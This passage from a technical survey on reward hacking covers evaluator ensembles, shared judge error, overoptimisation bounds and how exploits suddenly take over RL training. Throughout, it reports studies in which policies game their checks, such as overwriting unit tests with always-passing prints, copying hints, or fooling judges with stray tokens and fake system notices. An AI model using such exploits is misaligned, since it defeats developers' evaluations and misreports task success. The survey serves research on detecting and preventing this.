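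Some apparent disagreement is also irrelevant to training. Reward model scores have no natural zero, so one reward model may score every response to a prompt 2 points higher than another does without changing any ranking. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) measured this effect in ten reward models trained on identical data with identical settings. On reasoning prompts, the variance of the preferred response's score, on a scale from 1 to 20, averaged 4.71. The variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores averaged 0.09, so the models ranked the responses almost identically.

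An uncertainty penalty applied to the raw scores would count all of that spread as uncertainty. Similarly, the worst-case rule may keep picking whichever reward model has the lowest scale. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

Ensembles are only one way to estimate uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods:

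- several small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model
- several sets of lightweight adapters, which modify all the model's layers
- dropout, which switches off random parts of a single model and records how the score changes
- a Bayesian linear layer, which calculates uncertainty from how well the training data cover a response's features

Each method gives a range of plausible scores, and methods rank higher when their confident predictions are right. The Bayesian layer ranked first in most settings but trailed the small scoring networks on one of the three training datasets. The size and initialisation of the underlying model mattered more than the choice of method. Starting from a model already fine-tuned as a reward model helped considerably when the method left that model frozen. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

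These rankings come from a fixed benchmark, not from reinforcement learning, so they may not hold for the exploits that a policy finds in training.

### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement misses some errors. In a simple version of their model, evaluator j gives a response the score:

score = q + c + uⱼ

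Here q is the response's true quality, c is an error that all evaluators share, and uⱼ is evaluator j's individual error. Both kinds of error average zero over the policy's responses to a prompt and are independent of each other.

Averaging the scores gives q + c + ū, where ū is the average individual error. The individual errors partly cancel, but the shared error c remains in full. Subtracting this average from one evaluator's score cancels both q and c and leaves uⱼ − ū, so disagreement between evaluators does not reveal the shared error.

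To see how much error survives averaging, suppose that there are J evaluators, each with an error variance of σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors has J terms of σ², one per evaluator, and J(J − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean:

variance of the mean error = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J

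If the errors were independent, this would be σ²/J. The effective ensemble size is the number of independent evaluators that would give the same variance:

effective size = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, has an expected value of σ²(J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J. It and the variance of the mean always add up to σ², so whatever doesn't appear as disagreement remains in the reward. With σ² = 1:

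| Evaluators | Error correlation | Effective size | Variance left in the mean | Variance visible as disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.47 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 1.64 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. Adding more helps little, because at that correlation the effective number can't exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Ensembles whose evaluators disagree more have more reliable means.

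Measured correlations between LLM judges are lower than that but still substantial. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among the nine judges that provided about as much information as two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On those items, half of the judges' wrong labels were "contradiction".

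Using many versions of the same judge helps even less. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, used 21 judge configurations with an effective size of about 2.6. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between those from different families. Despite its small effective size, the panel outperformed every individual judge.

### What a search can exploit

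Variance describes a typical response, but best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning favour the responses that score highest. Afrin and Shihab therefore calculate how much the ensemble overrates the winner when it picks the best of K candidates. If v is the variance of the ensemble's mean error and the errors are normally distributed, then:

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

This leaves out any constant amount by which the ensemble overrates every response to the prompt, since a constant can't affect which response wins.

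The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the K candidates, so it is enough to bound the largest error. For any positive t, the exponential of t times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of t times every error. Each of those K terms averages exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the expected largest error is at most (log K)/t + tv/2. This is smallest when t = √(2 log K/v), which gives the bound √(2v log K).

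By the same argument, the selected response is on average worse in true quality than the best of the K candidates by at most twice the bound.

Because the square root of log K grows slowly, a small difference in v can greatly change the number of candidates allowed under the same bound. Suppose a developer accepts the bound for one evaluator choosing among 100 candidates. Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.6 could choose among about 870 candidates at the same bound, and five independent evaluators could choose among 100⁵, or 10 billion.

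The bound is often loose. In simulations with normally distributed errors and 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K, the average overstatement was at most 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality was at most 12%.

The bound also requires the evaluators' errors to keep averaging zero over the responses being searched. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated policy training can violate this condition by moving the policy towards responses that the evaluators consistently overrate. The bound can then be too low when developers most need it.

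### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

No better statistic can recover the shared error from the same scores. Suppose that a policy produces lists and plain prose equally often, and that three evaluators all give lists 1.8 and prose 1.0. Two explanations fit perfectly:

| | True quality of lists | True quality of prose | Shared error on lists | Shared error on prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
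| Lists are better | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| The evaluators are biased | 1.4 | 1.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

The scores, and therefore their average and spread, are identical in both cases. Training towards more lists is warranted in the first case but gains nothing in the second.

Afrin and Shihab prove that this ambiguity is general. If h is any function of the response that averages zero over the policy's responses, adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Real quality therefore can't be distinguished from shared error using the scores alone, however many evaluators there are. Resolving the ambiguity requires either outside evidence about quality or an assumption about the errors.

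### Measuring shared error with two anchors

An anchor is a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as a human rating, an exact check of the answer or another reward model. A natural way to audit an ensemble is to subtract an anchor's score from the ensemble's average and treat the difference as error.

The anchor makes errors too. If its error has variance τ² and is independent of the ensemble's, the measured variance is too high by τ². Subtracting the same anchor from every evaluator's score adds the anchor's error to every apparent error, where it looks like an error the evaluators share. Disagreement does not change, because the anchor's error cancels out.

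Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two anchors. Let ē be the ensemble's mean error, and let η₁ and η₂ be the errors of the anchors. Measuring the ensemble against each anchor gives ē − η₁ and ē − η₂. Their covariance is:

Var(ē) − Cov(ē, η₁) − Cov(ē, η₂) + Cov(η₁, η₂)

If the three errors are independent, the last three terms are zero and only the variance of interest remains. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, one anchor with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such anchors gave 0.623.

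The independence assumption is hard to meet. Suppose the correlation of 0.6 among the five evaluators comes from a shared bias towards long answers, and both anchors have exactly the same bias. The shared error then cancels, and the estimate is 0.08 instead of 0.68, so the ensemble would wrongly appear reliable in the audit. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact answer check and a held-out judge, over two closely related language models.

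### What audits of real reward models found

Afrin and Shihab tested five open reward models from three model families on responses from small language models. An ensemble of four had an effective size of 1.56 on one policy's responses and 1.49 on another's. Both figures depend on a single held-out reward model as the anchor, so its errors may have made the ensemble look more correlated than it was.

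A more careful comparison used all 31 possible combinations of the five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems, where the researchers could check the final answers. Each combination picked one of up to 32 candidates. With all five reward models, the results on 120 test problems were:

| Rule | Problems where it picked a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
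| Worst-case | 10.8% |
| Uncertainty-weighted | 10.8% |

At least one of the 32 candidates was correct on 36.7% of these problems, so every rule missed most of the available correct answers. The rules differed by only one to four problems, and none was reliably better than the mean. Averaged over all combinations, however, five reward models beat one by 2.8 percentage points. Using five also reduced how much the ensemble overrated its choice. Only about 3% of the policy's responses were correct, so the result may not carry over to stronger policies.

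The audits also show that good anchors are hard to find. Two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, a slight tendency to rank responses in opposite orders. Neither model can be treated as ground truth on those prompts without further evidence.

Afrin and Shihab tried to use two anchors to guarantee a limit that the ensemble's error would rarely exceed. With 80 pairs of responses, the guarantee was valid but useless, because the allowance for sampling error pushed every limit to the maximum possible value. The allowance was 0.61, while the median estimate of the error variance was 0.017. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

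### What happens as the ensemble grows

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, treat each reward model in an ensemble as an independent draw from one training process and assume that the policy perfectly optimises the mean score under a KL penalty. They prove that as the number of reward models n increases, the policy's gold reward approaches that of a policy trained on the process's average reward. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many reward models.

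A large enough ensemble of reward models prevents exploitation if their average reward equals the gold reward. But if the training process is biased, adding models only makes the average a more precise estimate of the biased reward, which the policy then optimises. For example, if the process overrates a closing phrase on average, the policy will still overuse it.

The speed of convergence also depends on a constant whose worst-case value in the paper is about 5 billion for scores between −1 and 1 and a penalty of 0.1. So although the theorem explains why ensembles help and where they stop helping, it doesn't give developers a practical ensemble size. The researchers did not test it on actual ensembles.

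Using different model families may reduce the shared bias, but it doesn't reliably prevent exploitation. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the average verdict of four language models from different families, including the policy itself. Accuracy on mathematics problems improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

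### Using disagreement in the reward

The uncertainty-weighted rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement. Banerjee and colleagues argue for dividing by the variance instead:

adjusted reward = (score − baseline)/variance

The baseline is an average score for the prompt, weighted towards responses with less variance between evaluators. Suppose two responses both score 2 points above the baseline, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 4. Dividing by the variance gives them adjusted rewards of 2 and 0.5. A response 2 points below the baseline with a variance of 4 gets −0.5. The policy therefore moves less in either direction when the evaluators disagree, whereas a penalty always pushes it away from uncertain responses.

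The researchers prove that, for small updates and normally distributed errors, weighting by uncertainty in this way minimises the risk that training makes the policy worse. Their practical algorithm only approximates the optimal update. They tested it with an ensemble of 20 reward models and a separate gold model, and measured how often the trained policy scored below the starting policy. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

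| Allowed distance from the starting policy | Unadjusted reward | Variance penalty (λ = 0.1) | Division by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% | 27% | 7% |
| 2 | 47% | 46% | 6% |
| 8 | 64% | 62% | 5% |

The variance penalty made almost no difference, but dividing by the variance greatly reduced the risk. The benefit was smaller for Pythia-1.4B, where the risk at the largest distance fell from 38% to 25%. A stronger penalty might have done better here, but raising λ to 1 increased the risk in the researchers' simulations.

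However, dividing by the variance can make a shared error worse. If all the evaluators overrate a response by 2 points and their scores have a variance of only 0.25, the division increases the error to 8 points. Because lower variance produces a larger adjusted reward, the method most strongly favours the exploits on which the evaluators agree.

### When disagreement is informative

Disagreement between evaluators on a response can be uninformative about the ensemble's error, even when individual errors are large. If the errors are normally distributed and equally variable for every response, the ensemble's mean error is statistically independent of the spread of its scores. Discarding the responses with the most disagreement would then leave the average size of that mean error unchanged.

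Disagreement is useful when evaluators' individual errors are larger on some responses than on others. This can happen when a response is unlike the training data and the evaluators extrapolate in different directions, or when an exploit works on only one of them. Banerjee and colleagues found that the spread between evaluators varied widely across responses, so disagreement could help identify those with larger individual errors.

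Filtering by disagreement also changes which errors remain. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses exploit one evaluator, 100 exploit all of them and 800 are sound. A filter removes 90 of the first group, none of the second and 40 of the sound responses. The share of exploits falls from 20% to about 13%, but 100 of the 110 remaining exploits work on every evaluator. Training on the remaining responses reinforces the kind of error that the filter misses. Disagreement may therefore become a weaker sign of error as training proceeds than it was when developers measured the link before training.

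An evaluator kept out of the reward is more informative than one included in it. When every evaluator contributes to the reward, training pushes the policy to score well on all of them, which tends to remove visible disagreement. Training against one reward model creates no such pressure to score well on the others. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about a policy's responses as reinforcement learning proceeded, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. A growing gap between the training reward and a held-out score is therefore a useful warning, but a stable gap could mean that both evaluators have the same fault.

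Labelling only the responses that evaluators disagree on would miss shared exploits, so developers need to check high-scoring responses that cause little disagreement. If a reliable check of 100 responses chosen at random from this group finds no exploits, the true rate in the group is probably below 3%.

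## Why does exploitation often set in suddenly?

A growing gap between the training reward and a held-out score is useful only if developers notice it in time, and many exploits stay rare for most of a training run, then take over within a few dozen steps. Reports of such jumps describe three different kinds of change, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others. A large model may exploit a reward that a smaller model trained the same way does not. A single policy may switch to exploiting the reward within a few steps of one run. A policy's behaviour may also change completely while its average score changes smoothly.

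### Jumps between small and large models

The best-known early evidence concerns model size. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on nine deliberately flawed proxies across four simulated environments. For each proxy, they trained separate policies with parameter counts spanning two to four orders of magnitude, and scored every policy on both the proxy and the true objective.

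| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
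| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari game | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification: Mapping and Mitigating Misaligned Models" uses the term "phase transition" for a rapid fall in true reward and rapid rise in proxy reward at some model size. The policy's behaviour usually changed as well. In one traffic task, small policies learned to merge a car onto a highway. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which raised average velocity because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the stopped car never reached its destination.

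This criterion is qualitative, and the policies being compared were trained separately at particular sizes, so a steep but continuous decline between two neighbouring sizes would also look like a jump. The policies were small control networks trained with hand-written rewards, and their thresholds can't be applied to language models trained against learned evaluators.

Increasing model size and increasing training time can also affect true reward differently under the same proxy. In the Atari game, giving too little weight to smooth movement caused no drop in true reward as policies grew, but with longer training, true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell.

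### A toy model of takeover

A simple model shows why an exploit can seem to come from nowhere within one run. Suppose that a policy has only two behaviours, a genuine attempt and an exploit, and the exploit earns Δ more reward on average. The policy keeps a number for each behaviour, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the two logits into probabilities. If u is the exploit's logit minus the other one, the exploit's share is:

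p = 1/(1 + exp(−u))

A small change in u changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Average reward is a constant plus Δp, so gradient ascent with learning rate η raises the exploit's logit at a rate of ηΔp(1 − p) and lowers the other logit at the same rate. The difference u therefore grows at 2ηΔp(1 − p). Converting this back into a probability brings in p(1 − p) a second time:

dp/dt = 2ηΔp²(1 − p)²

An exploit's growth rate contains a squared term because rarity slows growth in two ways. The policy seldom samples a rare exploit, so training seldom reinforces it. A given rise in the exploit's logit also adds fewer percentage points to its share of outputs when that share is small. An exploit with a 1% share grows about 640 times more slowly than one with a 50% share.

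Integrating the equation gives the time T that an exploit with starting share p₀ takes to reach 50%:

2ηΔT = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 log((1 − p₀)/p₀)

For a starting share of 1%, the right-hand side is 108.2, and 94.9 of that (88%) passes before the exploit reaches 10%. The total is 1,013 for a starting share of 0.1% and 10,017 for 0.01%. The term 1/p₀ dominates, so an exploit that is ten times rarer takes roughly ten times longer to take off.

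Another update rule gives a very different wait. The natural gradient measures a step by how far it moves the policy's probabilities, not its parameters, which removes one factor of p(1 − p):

dp/dt = ηΔp(1 − p)

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes as the limit of standard learning rules as steps become very small. Under this rule, the log odds of the exploit grow at a constant rate, and ηΔT equals log((1 − p₀)/p₀). This value is 4.6 for a starting share of 1%, 6.9 for 0.1% and 9.2 for 0.01%, so each tenfold drop in the starting share adds the same short delay.

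The table compares the two rules for an exploit that starts at 1%, with time scaled so that both reach 50% at step 100:

| Exploit's share | Step, ordinary gradient | Step, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48 | 15 |
| 5% | 77 | 36 |
| 10% | 88 | 52 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 112 | 148 |

Both curves are smooth, but on a chart of a whole run, the ordinary gradient's curve looks flat and then nearly vertical.

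GRPO falls between these rules. It divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges updates when rewards within a group hardly vary. In very large groups, the wait for an exploit that is ten times rarer would be only about 3.2 times as long. But in groups of eight, an exploit that appears in 0.1% of responses is missing from more than 99% of groups, and those groups do nothing to reinforce it, so a tenfold drop in its share again makes the wait roughly ten times as long. Larger groups still shorten the wait, because a very rare exploit's early growth in this model is proportional to √(g − 1), where g is the group size. Going from 16 to 64 responses per prompt therefore about doubles the speed. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, likewise found that sampling more responses per prompt can bring an earlier takeover in coding tasks.

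### How well the toy model fits

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from the model-training host Prime Intellect, provides a rough test. A language model with 1 billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using one chosen word. "Forgotten" initially appeared in 7.81% of stories and reached 50% in 11 steps, while "Tuesday" initially appeared in 0.16% and was in 47.7% after 100 steps.

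The starting share for "Tuesday" was 49 times lower, and the wait was a little over nine times longer. The ordinary gradient predicts a wait 38 times longer, the natural gradient 2.6 times and GRPO with very large groups about 8 times. This measurement can't show which law applies, because the published rates match counts of 50 and 1 in 640 stories, so the lower rate may rest on a single occurrence.

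A real policy has a vast number of possible responses that share parameters, so training on one can change the probability of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a replicator-like equation in which a response's growth equals its own probability times a sum over all responses. Each term depends on one response's probability, its advantage and how strongly training on it affects the response whose growth is being calculated. A rare exploit could therefore spread early if it resembles something that training already rewards.

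Shared parameters can also hold learning back. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out the exact dynamics of a small policy that learns two tasks at once. If J₁ and J₂ are its success rates, then:

dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

The positive term has the same form as the toy model, and the negative term is the setback from learning the other task. Such a policy often masters one task, stalls for a long time and then masters the other. The plateaus vanished under supervised learning, which supplies the right answer however rarely the policy would produce it. The reward was perfectly correct throughout, so a sudden rise after a flat stretch is not in itself a sign of exploitation and can also occur when a policy acquires a genuine skill.

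### How reward can rise while correctness falls

The toy model assumes that the exploit earns more than a genuine attempt. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that an exploit can take over without this advantage. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an automatic check supplies the reward. The paper divides a policy's responses into three populations: correct answers, exploits that the verifier accepts, and rejected responses. The verifier accepts every correct answer and rewards it the same as an exploit.

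Let a be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and h the share of accepted responses that are exploits. The policy's rate of correct answers is then a(1 − h). It rises when acceptance grows and falls when the accepted population shifts towards exploits. The loss outweighs the gain when:

a × dh/dt > (1 − h) × da/dt

Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of responses and 30% of those are exploits, so 56% of all responses are correct. Further training raises the acceptance rate to 82% and the share of accepted responses that are exploits to 33%. The higher acceptance rate adds about 1.4 percentage points of correctness, but the larger share of exploits removes about 2.4, so correctness falls by about 1 point while reward rises by 2.

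Moya and colleagues prove that, under exact gradient ascent, a stretch of training with rising reward and falling correctness occurs if and only if this inequality holds at some moment. They trace the growth of h to two causes:

- Exploits contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so they help to reinforce themselves. The paper calls this hack bias, and it is never negative.
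- Changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones may also favour exploits over correct answers. The paper calls this leakage. It can be negative, in which case it holds exploits back.

For a softmax policy with one response of each kind, the log odds of the exploit over the correct answer grow at a rate of (1 − a) × (P(exploit) − P(correct)). Whichever response starts out more common therefore increases its lead, just as one of two equally good answers crowds out the other.

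In the researchers' simulations, correctness also depended on the starting share of exploits among accepted responses. When that share was 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness improved and later declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning. Changing the starting share reversed the direction of correctness, even though training was continuous.

In another experiment, a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

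This experiment shows an exploit taking over, not the model discovering a rare one, because the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on examples that were 30% correct answers and 30% exploits. The simple softmax formula predicts no drift when the shares are equal. Copying a hint works the same way on every prompt, which is probably why it took over.

### Competition from genuine solutions

An exploit also competes with other ways of earning reward. In a toy model from the research group Geodesic, a policy can fail, attempt the task faithfully (which succeeds 80% of the time), or use an exploit that always works. When exploits were rare at the start, the policy learned the faithful solution first and switched to the exploit later.

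While most responses fail, the faithful solution grows faster because it is more common. Its advantage vanishes as average reward approaches 0.8, but at that point the exploit still has an advantage of 0.2. This would appear in a training log as normal learning, a plateau and then an unexpected second rise. If faithful attempts succeeded only 40% of the time, the exploit would have an advantage of 0.6 at the plateau and spread three times as fast from the same share.

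*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) found evidence for this competition in two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Test code, not a learned judge, evaluated their solutions to medium and hard programming problems. The models earned 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing every test. They could also overwrite the test function, though no prompt suggested it.

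Both models went through the same three phases in all five runs:

1. In roughly the first 10 steps, many responses rewrote the tests but failed, because the new tests still contained checks that the model's own solution couldn't pass.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly attempted the problems and solved few of them.
3. After that, rewritten tests returned, now with print statements that always passed.

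By the end of training, Phi-4-mini exploited the tests in 99.9% of its responses to new problems and Llama in 78.9%.

To find out what brought the exploit back, Wu and Tang limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit in stages from 50 to 10 shortened the second phase and brought exploitation back sooner in both models. When they used easier problems instead, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to exploitation, while Llama, which solved fewer, still did. The results from the limit are stronger evidence because it directly changes the supply of legitimate reward, whereas easier problems differ in other ways too.

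Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned what a passing output looks like by making genuine attempts in the second phase, and that this led to a better exploit. A simpler explanation, based on the toy model, is that print-statement rewrites may have been present from the start at a very low rate and grown unnoticed while training suppressed the common rewrites that failed. A chart that counts both kinds of rewrite as exploits would show exploitation falling and then rising, even if neither kind changed direction. Counting the two kinds separately from the first training step would help distinguish these explanations.

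Prime Intellect's experiments also support the role of competition. In another set of runs, the model received a hidden reward for the word "silver" alongside a visible reward for following writing instructions:

| Visible task | Steps until "silver" appeared in half of responses |
|---|---|
| Pass every check, almost never achieved | 38 |
| Pass the easiest check, always achieved | 47 |
| Pass any one check, always achieved | 51 |
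| Average over all the checks, gradually improving | 58 |
| Average over seven checks, gradually improving | 77 |

Impossible and trivial tasks both led to faster exploitation than tasks on which the model could improve. On both kinds of task, nearly all responses earn the same visible reward, so the hidden word is the main difference between them. The post gives only one figure for each condition, so small differences, such as 47 versus 51, may be due to chance.

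### A turn at the boundary

Genuine solutions can delay exploitation by competing with it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why true reward can rise for a while and then fall. The paper describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and any reward function increases fastest in one direction.

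Starting inside the polytope, training that follows the steepest path moves straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face. It can't go further in that direction, so it turns and follows the face. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is below 90 degrees, true reward must improve before the turn but may not improve after it.

Consider one prompt with three possible responses. The proxy gives an exploit 1, a correct answer 0.8 and a failure 0, while their gold rewards are 0.4, 1 and 0. The steepest path from an even mixture is:

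| Point on the path | Correct | Exploit | Failure | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Boundary | 44% | 56% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.40 |

At first, training replaces failures, and both proxy reward and true reward rise. Once there are no failures left, the only way to raise proxy reward is to replace correct answers with exploits.

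At the turn, the slope of gold reward changes abruptly, but gold reward itself doesn't jump. With a softmax policy, even the slope changes smoothly, because the policy never reduces a probability exactly to zero. A true discontinuity appears when the proxy changes instead of the policy. Full optimisation would end with only correct answers if the proxy gave the exploit 0.79, but with only exploits if it gave 0.81. Karwowski and colleagues describe the policy as snapping to a different endpoint when the angle between the two rewards passes a critical value.

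In tests on many small environments with randomly generated rewards, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. One remedy is to stop training when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its fastest possible rate, where θ is the largest angle the developer believes could separate the proxy from the true reward. In the three-response example, the rate drops from 0.75 to 0.14 at the boundary. With the actual angle of about 47 degrees, the threshold is 0.55, so the rule would stop training there.

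The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this reward because it must guard against every true reward within the angle θ, and most of those would have continued to improve. The rule also fails if the developer underestimates the angle.

### Is the onset truly discontinuous?

None of these results requires an exploit to appear from nothing during training. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* reports direct evidence of growth at rates too low for ordinary monitoring to notice. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on coding exploits and sampled it heavily at successive checkpoints:

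| Checkpoint | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.3% |
| 25 | 1.1% |
| 44 | 6.6% |
| 76 | 35% |
| 228 | 61% |

By checkpoint 44 the rate had grown more than 200-fold but was still below 7%. The 200-fold figure is uncertain because the starting rate is based on only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on the policy sampling the exploit itself, so reinforcement learning may not produce the same gradual growth. In Prime Intellect's results, which are closer to the case in question, words that started below 1% followed the same kind of curve as more common words, but later.

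Much of this growth would not show up in ordinary training logs. An exploit that appears in 0.1% of responses is absent from 77% of batches of 256 responses. A developer would see mostly zeros, with an occasional exploit that looks like noise.

Sampling adds one source of abruptness, because training can't directly reinforce an exploit until it first appears in a batch. If an exploit makes up 1 in 100,000 outputs, this takes about 390 batches of 256 outputs on average. Chance can therefore determine when the exploit starts to spread. Deng and colleagues found that the timing varied between repeated runs with identical settings. Averaging such runs can hide how fast each one changed, because if ten runs each jump at a different step, their average climbs slowly.

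The reported onset also depends on the threshold. Deng and colleagues used the first step at which at least half of the responses were exploits. EleutherAI used a rate of 10% and acknowledged that the choice was arbitrary. In CHERRL, the choice of thresholds moved one onset by more than 100 steps. In the toy model with the ordinary gradient, the onset is at step 48 with a 2% threshold and at step 100 with a 50% threshold.

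A threshold changes the time of onset but not the shape of the curve. Abruptness is better judged by comparing the time the exploit takes to go from 10% to 90% with the time it takes to reach 10%. With the ordinary gradient, the exploit takes 88 steps to reach 10% and fewer than 25 more to reach 90%. With the natural gradient, it takes 52 steps to reach 10% and another 96 to reach 90%, so the rise is hardly sudden.

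How sudden exploitation looks also depends on what it is plotted against. In the toy model, the exploit's takeover looks abrupt when plotted against training steps but fairly steady when plotted against KL divergence from the starting policy, the measure used in the smooth scaling laws of Gao and colleagues. The exploit reaches 10% at a KL divergence of 0.14 nats, 50% at 1.6 and 90% at 3.8.

Average reward can change little even when the responses change obviously. If a genuine answer earns 0.80 and an exploit 0.85, a complete switch from one to the other raises average reward by only 0.05. The exploits can also change in kind as they spread. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits that EleutherAI found had reasoning without words such as "cheat" or "bypass", and many looked accidental. By checkpoint 44, the share without such words had fallen to 16.7%, and the exploits had begun to look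 deliberate.

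## Can exploitation be predicted before training or caught early?

Exploits can spread unnoticed at first, so developers may try to estimate the risk before training or look for signs that appear before exploitation becomes common. Both approaches have worked in experiments, but most methods require knowing in advance what the exploit looks like.

### Exposure

A flaw in an evaluator matters only if the policy produces responses that trigger it. In Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the prediction therefore combines two rates that developers can measure before training:

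exposure = responses per step × share containing the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. Suppose each step uses 256 responses. If 2% of them contain a flawed pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1. The judge might accept another flawed pattern 90% of the time, but if that pattern appears in only 0.5% of responses, its exposure is about 1.2. Training then rewards the first pattern more than twice as often, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second when it appears.

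Lyu and colleagues tested this idea on mathematics problems, using judges that compare the policy's answer with a known correct one. They chose 14 patterns that contain no mathematics, such as a lone "{", the word "True", the opening "Thought process:" and a fake system notice, and measured how often each of seven judges accepted each pattern across 471 problems. xVerify-0.5B-I, a small model built for checking answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. The largest judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted "{" on 84.7%.

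The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced these patterns unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by answers showing the patterns. They trained three versions of the policy and rotated each pattern's share of the training examples between 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.0%, so that every pattern appeared once at each level, regardless of how easily it fooled the judges. They then sampled 4,000 responses from each version on each set of problems to measure how often each pattern appeared.

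### Which exploit came first

Of the 36 main GRPO runs, 24 were with four core judges, 9 were with three judges reserved for testing the prediction, and 3 were controls without planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. The researchers tracked the share of test outputs that contained a pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited once this share had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

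In all 12 runs where the policy exploited its judge, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking patterns by the judge's false-positive rate alone identified that pattern in 6 runs, and ranking them by starting frequency alone identified it in 2. In 5 runs, neither ranking identified it.

The false-positive rate is still informative. Across the 24 core runs, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time. Exposure mainly helps identify which of several serious flaws the policy will exploit first.

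The 12 runs shared only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six further runs, each with its own starting policy, provide a stricter one. The researchers planted just two patterns per policy, making up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. The first run of each pair had these results:

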